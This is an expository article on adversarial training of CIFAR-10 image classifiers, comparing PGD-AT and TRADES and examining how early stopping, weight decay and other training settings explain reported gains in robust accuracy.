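# Which training ingredients explain the gains in adversarial robustness: the evidence from controlled ablations

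## What robust accuracy measures and why its rise needed explaining

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Image classifiers built on neural networks are very susceptible. On RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this problem, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly and 0.0% of the same images under attack. The most successful remedy so far is adversarial training, in which a program attacks the images at every training step and the network learns from the attacked versions. The network that set the standard for this method in 2018 labels 44% of test images correctly under attack. By 2024 the best network reached almost 74%.

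Over those years researchers built larger networks, changed the loss, averaged weights, swapped activation functions, augmented the training images and added millions of new ones, often making several of these changes in a single paper. The leaderboard records how much robustness rose but not which changes raised it.

Most of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. Researchers train networks on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000.

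### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, the set of image changes the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, the usual threat model allows each colour value of each pixel to change by at most 8/255. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. This set of changes is called an L-infinity ball of radius ε = 8/255, because the L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value. The attacker also knows the network completely, including its weights.

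Under this threat model, a network is described by its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Nobody can compute that number for a network of useful size, since the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report accuracy under a particular attack, which is an upper bound because a better attack may cause more errors. Methods that prove robustness give a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues judge it often far too low to be informative, and the leaderboard leaves it out.

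Unless stated otherwise, robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks described below. Differences in accuracy are in percentage points, called "points" for short.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The modern form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the task as two nested optimisation problems:

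$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta\in S}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big) \Big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and 𝒟 is the distribution they are drawn from. The perturbation δ comes from the allowed set S. The network f, with weights θ, turns the perturbed image into a probability for each class, and the loss ℓ is large when the correct class receives a low probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

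For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in S and repeats the update

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(f(x+\delta^{(k)};\theta),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change each colour value to increase the loss. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so every value moves up or down by the full step size α. The projection then moves any value that is more than 8/255 from its original value back to that limit. PGD-K is the attack with K such steps. The original recipe for CIFAR-10 used PGD-7 with steps of 2/255 during training.

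A local search of this kind might miss the worst perturbation. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses gradients of the loss. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. They measured 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20, and RobustBench lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack. Other networks have fared much worse, as the next part shows.

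PGD adversarial training (PGD-AT) puts the perturbation found by PGD, written δ̂, into the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PGD-AT}} = \ell_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x+\hat\delta;\theta),\,y\big)$$

The training step treats δ̂ as a constant. The loss has no term for the clean image, which lowers clean accuracy. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

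The main rival to this loss is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Their starting point is that the errors of a classifier under attack fall into two groups: images that it gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary between two classes. TRADES has a term for each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} = \ell_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x;\theta),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,f(x;\theta)\big)$$

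The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. D_KL in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ and equals zero when they are identical. The attack in TRADES searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, regardless of the correct label. It has to start from a small random displacement because the divergence is at its minimum at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero.

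The weight β controls the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who write it as 1/λ, report that raising it from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.14% to 56.61% and reduced clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92%.

### Weak attacks and gradient masking

A weak attack can reverse a comparison, as it did for the same two networks. Zhang and colleagues also attacked them with a version of the C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and recorded 84.03% for the weight of 1 and 81.24% for the weight of 6. Both figures are far too high, and the higher one belongs to the network that is clearly less robust under PGD-20. Another weak attack, based on the L-BFGS optimiser, also reversed the order. The name of an attack is not much of a guide to its strength, since Mądry and colleagues maximised the C&W loss with 30 steps of PGD and brought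 their own network down to 46.8%, close to its PGD-20 figure.

Some training methods cause gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead weak attacks, so it resists them but fails under stronger ones. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a large network with MART, a loss variant that puts more weight on misclassified images. Its accuracy was 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger set of attacks, so PGD-20 overstated its robustness by about ten points.

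One cause of masking is simple enough to follow in the algebra. A network first computes a score z_i for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities p_i. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \ell_{\text{CE}} = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The sum runs over the wrong classes j. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, every p_j in the sum is close to 0, and so is the gradient. With limited numerical precision, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero and PGD makes no progress. Multiplying every logit by a large constant produces this state without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network in which nearly all gradient entries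 were zero for this reason. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

AutoAttack is their answer. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which removes the need to choose a step size: the step starts at 2ε, and at set checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stopped, and resumes from the best point so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other maximises the difference of logits ratio,

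$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

in which z_first and z_third denote the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so scale alone can no longer hide the gradient. (AutoAttack uses a form of it that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.) The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all and works from up to 5,000 queries to the network, which makes it useful against networks with masked gradients.

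AutoAttack has nothing to tune, so two laboratories that run it run the same test. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, for 13 of them, measured robust accuracy more than 10% lower than reported.

RobustBench independently applies the test to submitted networks. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that AutoAttack can assess fairly. They exclude networks with zero gradients, random components, or an optimisation loop inside the prediction step, because such designs tend to obstruct attacks without making the network more robust. Even admitted entries can fall far short of their claimed robustness. One defence from a leading 2020 conference has 93.79% clean accuracy but 0.26% robust accuracy.

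AutoAttack, too, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest figure that any attack has reached. The top model can differ between the two columns. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, uses only AutoAttack and lists MeanSparse, a modification of an already trained network, as the most robust model at 75.28%. On RobustBench, an attack adapted to that modification lowers the model's accuracy to 73.10%, and the model ranks second.

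### The rise

Improving robust accuracy without extra data is a different achievement from improving it with extra data. Here, extra data means training images beyond CIFAR-10's own 50,000, whether people collected them or a generative model produced them. The leaderboard's "extra data" mark is narrower, because an entry whose only additional images are synthetic gets a note instead.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, CVPR 2023) plots the successive best results for training without extra data. Besides the works already named, its series includes Rice and colleagues (2020) and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021). The figures with extra data come from RobustBench as of 2 April 2026. They add Carmon and colleagues (2019), Wang and colleagues (2023) and the top entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024). Almost all the networks are Wide ResNets, written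 WRN-d-w for d layers and a width multiplier of w. A WRN-28-10 has 36 million weights and a WRN-70-16 has 267 million.

| Work | Year | Network | Extra data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | WRN-34-10 | none | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 2019 | WRN-34-10 | none | 53.08% |
| Rice and colleagues | 2020 | WRN-34-20 | none | 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | WRN-70-16 | none | 57.20% |
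| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2021 | WRN-70-16 | none | 60.07% |
| Huang and colleagues | 2023 | RobustResNet-A4 | none | 61.10% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | WRN-28-10 | collected | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | WRN-70-16 | collected | 65.88% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 2021 | WRN-70-16 | collected | 66.58% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
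| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose 17 points without extra data and close to 30 from the first row to the last. The 60.07% and 61.10% results are not on the leaderboard, so they lack its independent check. The record has also not changed for some time. Bunzel (July 2026) counted 98 robust models on this part of RobustBench, none later than 2024.

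The table doesn't show how much each method contributed, because successive entries differ in more than one ingredient. The first step is a nine-point gain from PGD-AT to TRADES. Both networks are WRN-34-10s, and the obvious difference between them is the loss. Yet when Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with each loss in the same set-up, PGD-AT reached 50.80% and TRADES 51.91%. Most of the nine points must have come from other differences between the two training runs. (A small part comes from the test, since the TRADES entry uses a slightly smaller radius of 0.031, or about 7.9/255.) Rice and colleagues then matched TRADES with the plain PGD-AT loss by stopping before robust overfitting, the late decline of robust test accuracy during training, but they used a network twice as wide.

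The rows further down differ in even more ways. Between Rice and Gowal, the network, the loss, the activation function and the treatment of the weights all changed. Between Wang and Bartoldson, the network grew and the number of generated images rose sixfold. Network size alone can make a large difference. The 2021 paper *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* has three entries on RobustBench, each with 100 million generated images, and their robust accuracy is 58.63% for a small 18-layer network, 63.44% for a WRN-28-10 and 66.11% for a WRN-70-16. Comparing a new loss on a large network with an old loss on a small one can therefore credit the loss with several points that came from the larger network.

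### Ablation, interaction and seed noise

The remedy is an ablation, an experiment that changes one training ingredient and holds the rest fixed. Ablations are better than the leaderboard for finding out which ingredient caused a gain, but they also have a weakness. As a hypothetical example, suppose a baseline recipe gives 50% robust accuracy and there are two tricks to test, A and B.

| | Without B | With B |
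|---|---|---|
| Without A | 50% | 50% |
| With A | 50% | 52% |

A researcher who adds tricks A and B to the baseline one at a time finds that neither has any effect, and discards both. A second researcher starts from the full recipe and removes them one at a time. Each removal lowers robust accuracy by two points, so A and B seem to contribute four points between them, although the whole gain is two. Both ablations are correct, but their results differ because the tricks interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The size of the interaction is the effect of A with B minus the effect of A without B, which here is two points. Measuring it requires testing all four combinations (neither trick, A alone, B alone, and both).

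A further difficulty is that two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different networks, because training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. Seed noise is the spread in results between runs that differ only in their random seed. Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline WRN-28-10 ten times and obtained a robust accuracy of 50.80% ± 0.23. Huang and colleagues also repeated their experiments with different seeds and report spreads of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 points under PGD-20 for a much larger network.

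Though small compared with the 17 points in the table, these numbers are large relative to many of the individual improvements in the literature. If the ± 0.23 is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33, which is the size of the gap between the TRADES row and the Rice row. An interaction combines four runs, so its standard deviation would be twice that of a single run, or 0.46. Establishing an interaction of half a point would take many repetitions of every cell.

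Testing every combination of ingredients soon takes too much compute. Ten ingredients, each present or absent, make 1,024 recipes. Gowal and colleagues trained one WRN-28-10 in about an hour and a half on 32 Google TPU cores, so running each recipe once would occupy that hardware for about 64 days. Repeat runs would add to that, and the WRN-28-10 is a network of modest size. Researchers therefore mostly vary one ingredient at a time around a single baseline, which leaves most possible interactions unmeasured.

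## Early stopping compared with newer training losses

Much of the nine-point gap between the Mądry and TRADES entries comes from when each group stopped training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that a network's robust accuracy peaks around the middle of a typical adversarial training run and then drops substantially. They concluded that plain PGD-AT, stopped at the right time, does as well as the losses proposed to replace it.

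### Robust overfitting along a training curve

Their main example is a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, starts at 0.1 and drops to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. They tracked the network's error rate on test images under PGD-10. The accuracies below are 100% minus these error rates and are several points higher than AutoAttack would give.

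Robust accuracy on the test images jumps to 56.8% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then declines, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs. Meanwhile, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, a pattern called robust overfitting. The decline doesn't show up in clean accuracy, which is 86.1% when robust accuracy peaks and 86.6% at the end. In ordinary training, test performance tends to keep improving for as long as training lasts, and researchers had kept the habit of training to the end when they used adversarial training.

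Rice and colleagues found the same decline on three other datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.4%. The fall began before the first drop in the learning rate, probably because training started at a lower rate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, robust accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.4%. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they continued training a robust network that other researchers had released. Its robust accuracy under perturbations of up to 4/255 rose from 33.6% to 37.3%, then fell to an average of 14.5%, with large swings from epoch to epoch.

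Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 starts when the learning rate drops, so Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules, including a linear and a cosine decline. All four still led to robust overfitting, and their robust accuracy peaked lower than with the schedule that uses sudden drops. A short schedule can avoid the fall in robust accuracy by ending at the peak, but this is effectively early stopping, and it works only if the researcher picks the right number of epochs.

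### Choosing the checkpoint

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, with the best robust accuracy. The figure of 56.8% is the highest score that any checkpoint reached on the test images. Each score depends partly on which 10,000 images happen to be in the test set, so picking the maximum favours checkpoints that suit those images by chance, and the winning score is on average too high. This bias grows with the number of checkpoints and with the noise between them, so it raises the score of a method with an erratic training curve more than that of a method with a smooth one.

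The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using images that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images as a validation set and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network with 18 layers. The checkpoint with the best validation score had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score. This 0.2-point bias is too small to explain an eight-point decline, but it matters for small differences, such as the 0.34 points between the TRADES and Rice entries on the leaderboard.

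Gowal and colleagues used the same safeguard, running PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images throughout training. They add that the validation attack needs to be strong. If it is weak, a checkpoint with masked gradients gets a high score, and early stopping selects a network that a stronger attack will break.

### Other remedies for overfitting

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have many other ways to reduce overfitting. Rice and colleagues tested several of them on the ResNet-18, each at the best setting they found:

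- An L1 or L2 penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. The L2 version is weight decay.
- Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image.
- Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion.
- Semi-supervised training adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs from the web, which an ordinary classifier has labelled automatically.

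| Method | Best checkpoint on the test set | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.3% | 53.1% (validation choice) |
| L1 penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| L2 penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Semi-supervised data | 59.8% | 52.9% |

(For the L2 penalty, the main text and the appendix of the paper give different final figures.)

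At the end of training, none of the remedies reaches the 53.1% robust accuracy that early stopping achieves on its own. The penalties and Cutout fall short because at low strength they don't prevent overfitting, and at high strength they restrict the network too much for it to become very robust. With Mixup, robust accuracy keeps rising slowly instead of declining, but it reaches no higher level.

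Combining a remedy with early stopping hardly helps either, except when the remedy is semi-supervised data. The L2 penalty leads by 0.3 points and mixup by 0.4, but seed noise could easily produce differences this small, and Rice and colleagues report only the spread over the last five epochs of a single run. They also varied weight decay only in coarse steps, although finer adjustments matter a good deal, and they did not combine Cutout or mixup with weight averaging.

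The semi-supervised data raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 6.5 points, to 59.8%. Part of this gain could be luck, because 59.8% is a maximum on the test set and the network's robust accuracy varied by almost ten points late in training. But Gowal and colleagues, who chose checkpoints on a validation set, saw a similar gain when they added the same 500,000 images to the training of a WRN-28-10. Its robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 58.41% under their stronger attacks. The gain is therefore real, though it comes from the information in the added images rather than from better use of the original data. Adding the images also doubled the computation per epoch in Rice and colleagues' set-up.

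Finally, Rice and colleagues tested whether network size causes robust overfitting, since classical statistics suggests that larger networks overfit more. They trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths, and robust overfitting occurred at every width. Doubling the width multiplier from 10 to 20 raised robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% at the best checkpoint and from 48.6% to 51.2% at the final one. Greater width thus improves robust accuracy but doesn't replace early stopping, because the wider network, with about four times as many weights, is still much less accurate at the end of training than the narrower one at its best checkpoint.

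### The claim that PGD-AT matches TRADES

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES under PGD-20, which many researchers regarded as a substantial advance over PGD-AT. Under the same attack, the best PGD-AT checkpoint from Rice and colleagues reached 57.7%. Rice and colleagues say TRADES used the same WRN-28-10 architecture as they did, but RobustBench lists the TRADES network as a WRN-34-10. If RobustBench is right, PGD-AT matched TRADES with a slightly smaller network.

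They also ran the public TRADES code until training converged and found that it suffered from robust overfitting too. The results below use their own, slightly stronger version of PGD.

| | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 56.8% | 55.0% |
| End of training | 48.6% | 49.4% |

TRADES and PGD-AT differ by less than two points when both stop at the same stage. TRADES has a large lead, 6.4 points, only when its best checkpoint is compared with the final checkpoint of PGD-AT. Comparing the published figures creates the same mismatch, because the recipe of Mądry and colleagues runs for 200 epochs without early stopping, whereas the TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and ends at epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES with the 100-epoch schedule described in its paper, the best checkpoint came just after this learning-rate drop.

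Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone can match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on PGD-AT. These improvements include TRADES, logit pairing, which changes the loss, and feature denoising, which changes the network. If they are right, researchers spent two years comparing new methods with a baseline that was about eight points too low, and a new loss could look like an improvement only because the network was saved at a better point in training.

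Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, reviewed 21 implementations of adversarial training and found only two that stopped training early, those of TRADES and of Rice and colleagues. Some of the other 19 may not have lost robustness as a result, because their schedules end soon after the first drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues' claim that early stopping matches the gains of "virtually all" the newer methods is also less well supported than their result for TRADES, the only one of those methods they retrained. For the others they relied on published results, which differ in much more than the stopping time.

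### The same comparison with matched settings

Pang and colleagues noticed a puzzle. TRADES had stopped early all along, so early stopping on the PGD-AT side should have made the comparison fair and left the better loss in front. Yet PGD-AT came out ahead. They compared the two codebases and found three further differences:

- Weight decay was 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the TRADES code and 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the code of Rice and colleagues.
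- During training, the PGD attack in TRADES started from the image plus Gaussian noise. The attack in the other codebase started from a point drawn uniformly from the whole allowed range.
- Batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, ran in different modes while the program generated the attacks. TRADES used eval mode, which rescales with running averages from earlier batches. Rice and colleagues used train mode, which rescales with the statistics of the current batch.

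Differences in training settings can shift robust accuracy by about five points, mostly because of weight decay. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with both losses under several settings and kept the best checkpoint each time, so the losses can be compared under both matched and mismatched settings.

| Settings | Attack | PGD-AT | TRADES | Lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each codebase's own weight decay and mode | PGD-10 | 56.60% | 54.58% | −2.02 |
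| Each codebase's own weight decay and mode | AutoAttack | 52.19% | 51.54% | −0.65 |
| Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ and train mode for both | PGD-10 | 56.60% | 57.41% | +0.81 |
| Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ and train mode for both | AutoAttack | 52.19% | 53.83% | +1.64 |

With each codebase's own settings, PGD-AT leads by two points under PGD-10, close to the 1.8 that Rice and colleagues found, but TRADES leads when the settings are equal. Switching from PGD-10 to AutoAttack lowers PGD-AT's accuracy by 4.4 points and TRADES's by 3.6. On a WRN-34-20 with equal settings, PGD-AT is 0.2 points ahead under PGD-10, but TRADES is 1.0 point ahead under AutoAttack. PGD-AT's reported lead therefore came partly from the lower weight decay used for TRADES and partly from testing with PGD-10, which favours PGD-AT more than AutoAttack does.

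These results do not include a measure of seed noise. Gowal and colleagues give one in the comparison already mentioned, where TRADES reached 51.91% and PGD-AT 50.80% ± 0.23 with the same weight decay and early stopping on a validation set. They presented this as a correction to Rice and colleagues. The PGD-AT figure summarises ten runs, whereas the TRADES figure comes from the better of two. If TRADES runs vary as much as PGD-AT runs, picking the better of two adds at most 0.13 points on average, which leaves TRADES about one point ahead, roughly four times the seed noise. With the 500,000 additional images, TRADES again led by about one point, 59.45% to 58.41%.

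MART, a newer loss, did no better than TRADES. Gowal and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 51.93% without additional images, level with TRADES, and at 58.25% with them, slightly below plain PGD-AT.

TRADES gains its one-point lead in robust accuracy partly by giving up clean accuracy, which was 82.74% in the same experiments, about two points below that of PGD-AT. PGD-AT can make a similar trade if the attack during training is stronger than the one in the test. When Gowal and colleagues trained PGD-AT with perturbations of up to 9.6/255 instead of 8/255, its robust accuracy rose to 51.81%, 0.1 points below that of TRADES, with 83.60% clean accuracy. With the additional images, the larger perturbations were less effective and left TRADES 0.7 points ahead.

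In the published PGD-20 results, TRADES scores 10.8 points higher than the original PGD-AT network. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, early stopping improved PGD-AT by 8.2 points, about three quarters of that gap. Their PGD-AT network was also nearly three points better than the original before early stopping, and Pang and colleagues attribute part of its strength to well-chosen settings. Together, the two gains bring PGD-AT level with the published TRADES result. TRADES also improves with the same weight decay, and when both methods use early stopping, it keeps a lead of 1.0 to 1.6 points under strong attacks.

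## Weight decay and other overlooked settings

The mismatch in weight decay between the two codebases was typical of the field. The 21 implementations that Pang and colleagues reviewed differ widely in their basic training settings. Only three, the original by Mądry and colleagues and two later ones, agree on every item in the table.

| Setting | Values across the 21 methods |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 × 10⁻⁴ in four, 2 × 10⁻⁴ in nine, 5 × 10⁻⁴ in eight |
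| Batch size | 32 to 256, with 128 in eleven |
| Starting or peak learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Training length | 30 to 300 epochs |
| Learning-rate schedule | sudden drops in most, a cosine decline in two, a single rise and fall in one |
| Early stopping of training | two methods |
| Warm-up of the learning rate or the perturbation size | four methods |

Pang and colleagues think the weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ spread from the code of Mądry and colleagues. A researcher who trains a new method with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and compares it with Mądry and colleagues' published result is therefore testing the method and the weight decay at once.

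In the dispute over TRADES and PGD-AT, Rice and colleagues used a higher weight decay for PGD-AT than for TRADES. Pang and colleagues show in their conference slides that TRADES did better in both comparisons that used equal weight decay, one by Zhang and colleagues at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and one by Gowal and colleagues at 5 × 10⁻⁴.

### The default recipe

Pang and colleagues measured the settings one at a time, starting from PGD-AT with the hyperparameters of Rice and colleagues: a batch size of 128, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The network used ReLU, the standard activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Training lasted 110 epochs, and the learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 105, which left little time for robust overfitting.

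They trained two networks this way and attacked them with PGD-10, restarted five times per image, and with AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 reached 82.52% accuracy on clean images, 53.58% under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack. The WRN-34-10 reached 86.07% on clean images, 56.60% under PGD-10 and 52.19% under AutoAttack.

For every run, they report the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy, and they don't mention using held-out images to choose it. Each PGD-10 figure is therefore the maximum across checkpoints and slightly too high. The AutoAttack figures are less inflated because AutoAttack wasn't used to choose the checkpoint, so they are the better guide wherever both exist.

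### The effect of weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights θ to the training loss, with a strength λ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each update then becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$$

so every step shrinks all weights by a fraction ηλ before the gradient moves them. With η = 0.1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, the shrinkage is 0.005% per step, or about 2% over the 391 steps of an epoch. With λ = 1 × 10⁻⁴ it is about 0.4% per epoch. The difference looks minor, and in ordinary training it is: Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 on unmodified images with different values and got similar clean accuracy each time. In adversarial training the same change had one of the largest effects in their study.

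| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

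On the WRN-34-10, raising weight decay from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ adds 7.2 points of accuracy under PGD-10 and 5.8 under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy changes by only 0.2 points, so a researcher tuning for it would have no reason to choose the higher value. At the highest weight decay, doubling the network's width roughly quadruples the number of weights but adds only about one point under AutoAttack. These are single runs, but the 5.8-point gain is far larger than any seed noise that researchers have measured on CIFAR-10.

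A larger weight decay raises the best robust accuracy a network reaches and also delays the decline caused by overfitting. The training curves show that with a small weight decay, the network learns faster at first, but its robust accuracy starts to fall earlier. This decline, which early stopping avoids, can't explain the differences in the table, because the table already uses the best checkpoint of each run. Pang and colleagues also retrained the networks with the two lower values and dropped the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting began. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one with 5 × 10⁻⁴ but were still less robust.

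### Why weight decay might help

Pang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They plotted two-dimensional slices of input space around test images. One axis follows the perturbation that PGD-10 finds, the other follows a random direction, and colour marks where the network still gives the correct label. The correct region extends farther from the image with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ than with 1 × 10⁻⁴.

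This evidence is thin because it consists of a small set of plots, with no average distance to the decision boundary over the test set. Even a full measurement would explain little, because an image counts as robustly classified exactly when no boundary lies within the allowed distance. A network with higher robust accuracy must therefore have more images with wide margins, whatever the cause.

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured how much adding random noise to a trained network's weights raises its loss on attacked images. A small rise means the network is in a flat region of the loss, where a slight mismatch between training and test images should do less damage. On a ResNet-18, stronger weight decay reduced this rise from 1.21 to 0.50. Across all the networks they trained, the rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the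 loss on attacked test images.

Flatness can be measured, but its correlation with robustness does not show that it causes robustness, and there are exceptions. Networks with the smooth activation function SiLU were less flat than the baseline but had higher robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues also ruled out the simpler idea that small weights are robust in themselves. When they halved or doubled the weights in all convolutional layers of a trained network, its accuracy under PGD-20 changed by no more than 0.1 points, because batch normalisation cancels the scale. Weight decay must therefore affect robustness in such a network mainly by changing the course of training.

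Stutz and colleagues also provide a partial check on the size of the effect. Stronger weight decay raised robust accuracy from 37.2% to 41.9% at the end of training, but made almost no difference with early stopping (45.4% for the baseline and 45.2% with stronger weight decay). Pang and colleagues found a six-point gain at the best checkpoint, but they tested a different range. They moved from too little weight decay to a good value, while Stutz and colleagues added more to a baseline that already had a substantial amount. Past a certain point, extra weight decay seems only to delay overfitting, which early stopping does anyway. The figures from Stutz and colleagues are rough, since they tested on 1,000 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points.

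### The other settings

Pang and colleagues changed the remaining settings from their defaults one at a time. The table shows the resulting change in robust accuracy in percentage points, measured with AutoAttack unless marked PGD-10. Ranges cover the variants they tried. The last row repeats the weight-decay result for comparison.

| Change to the default recipe | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
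| Label smoothing, strength 0.1 to 0.4 | +0.25 to +0.73 | +0.51 to +0.81 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | +0.72 (PGD-10) | +0.51 |
| Eval mode for batch normalisation during attacks | +0.24 | −0.26 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | −0.39 to −0.14 | −0.44 to −0.06 |
| Perturbation warm-up | −0.34 to −0.03 | −0.49 to −0.13 |
| Other variants of SGD | −0.29 to 0.00 | −0.54 to −0.26 |
| Batch size 64, 256 or 512, learning rate scaled | −1.10 to −0.22 (PGD-10) | −1.74 to −0.51 (PGD-10) |
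| Batch size 64, 256 or 512, learning rate fixed | −2.89 to −1.38 (PGD-10) | −6.43 to −1.91 (PGD-10) |
| Weaker attacks early in training | −2.55 to −1.91 | −2.75 to −2.00 |
| Adam instead of SGD | −4.47 | −5.67 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | −6.12 | −6.40 |
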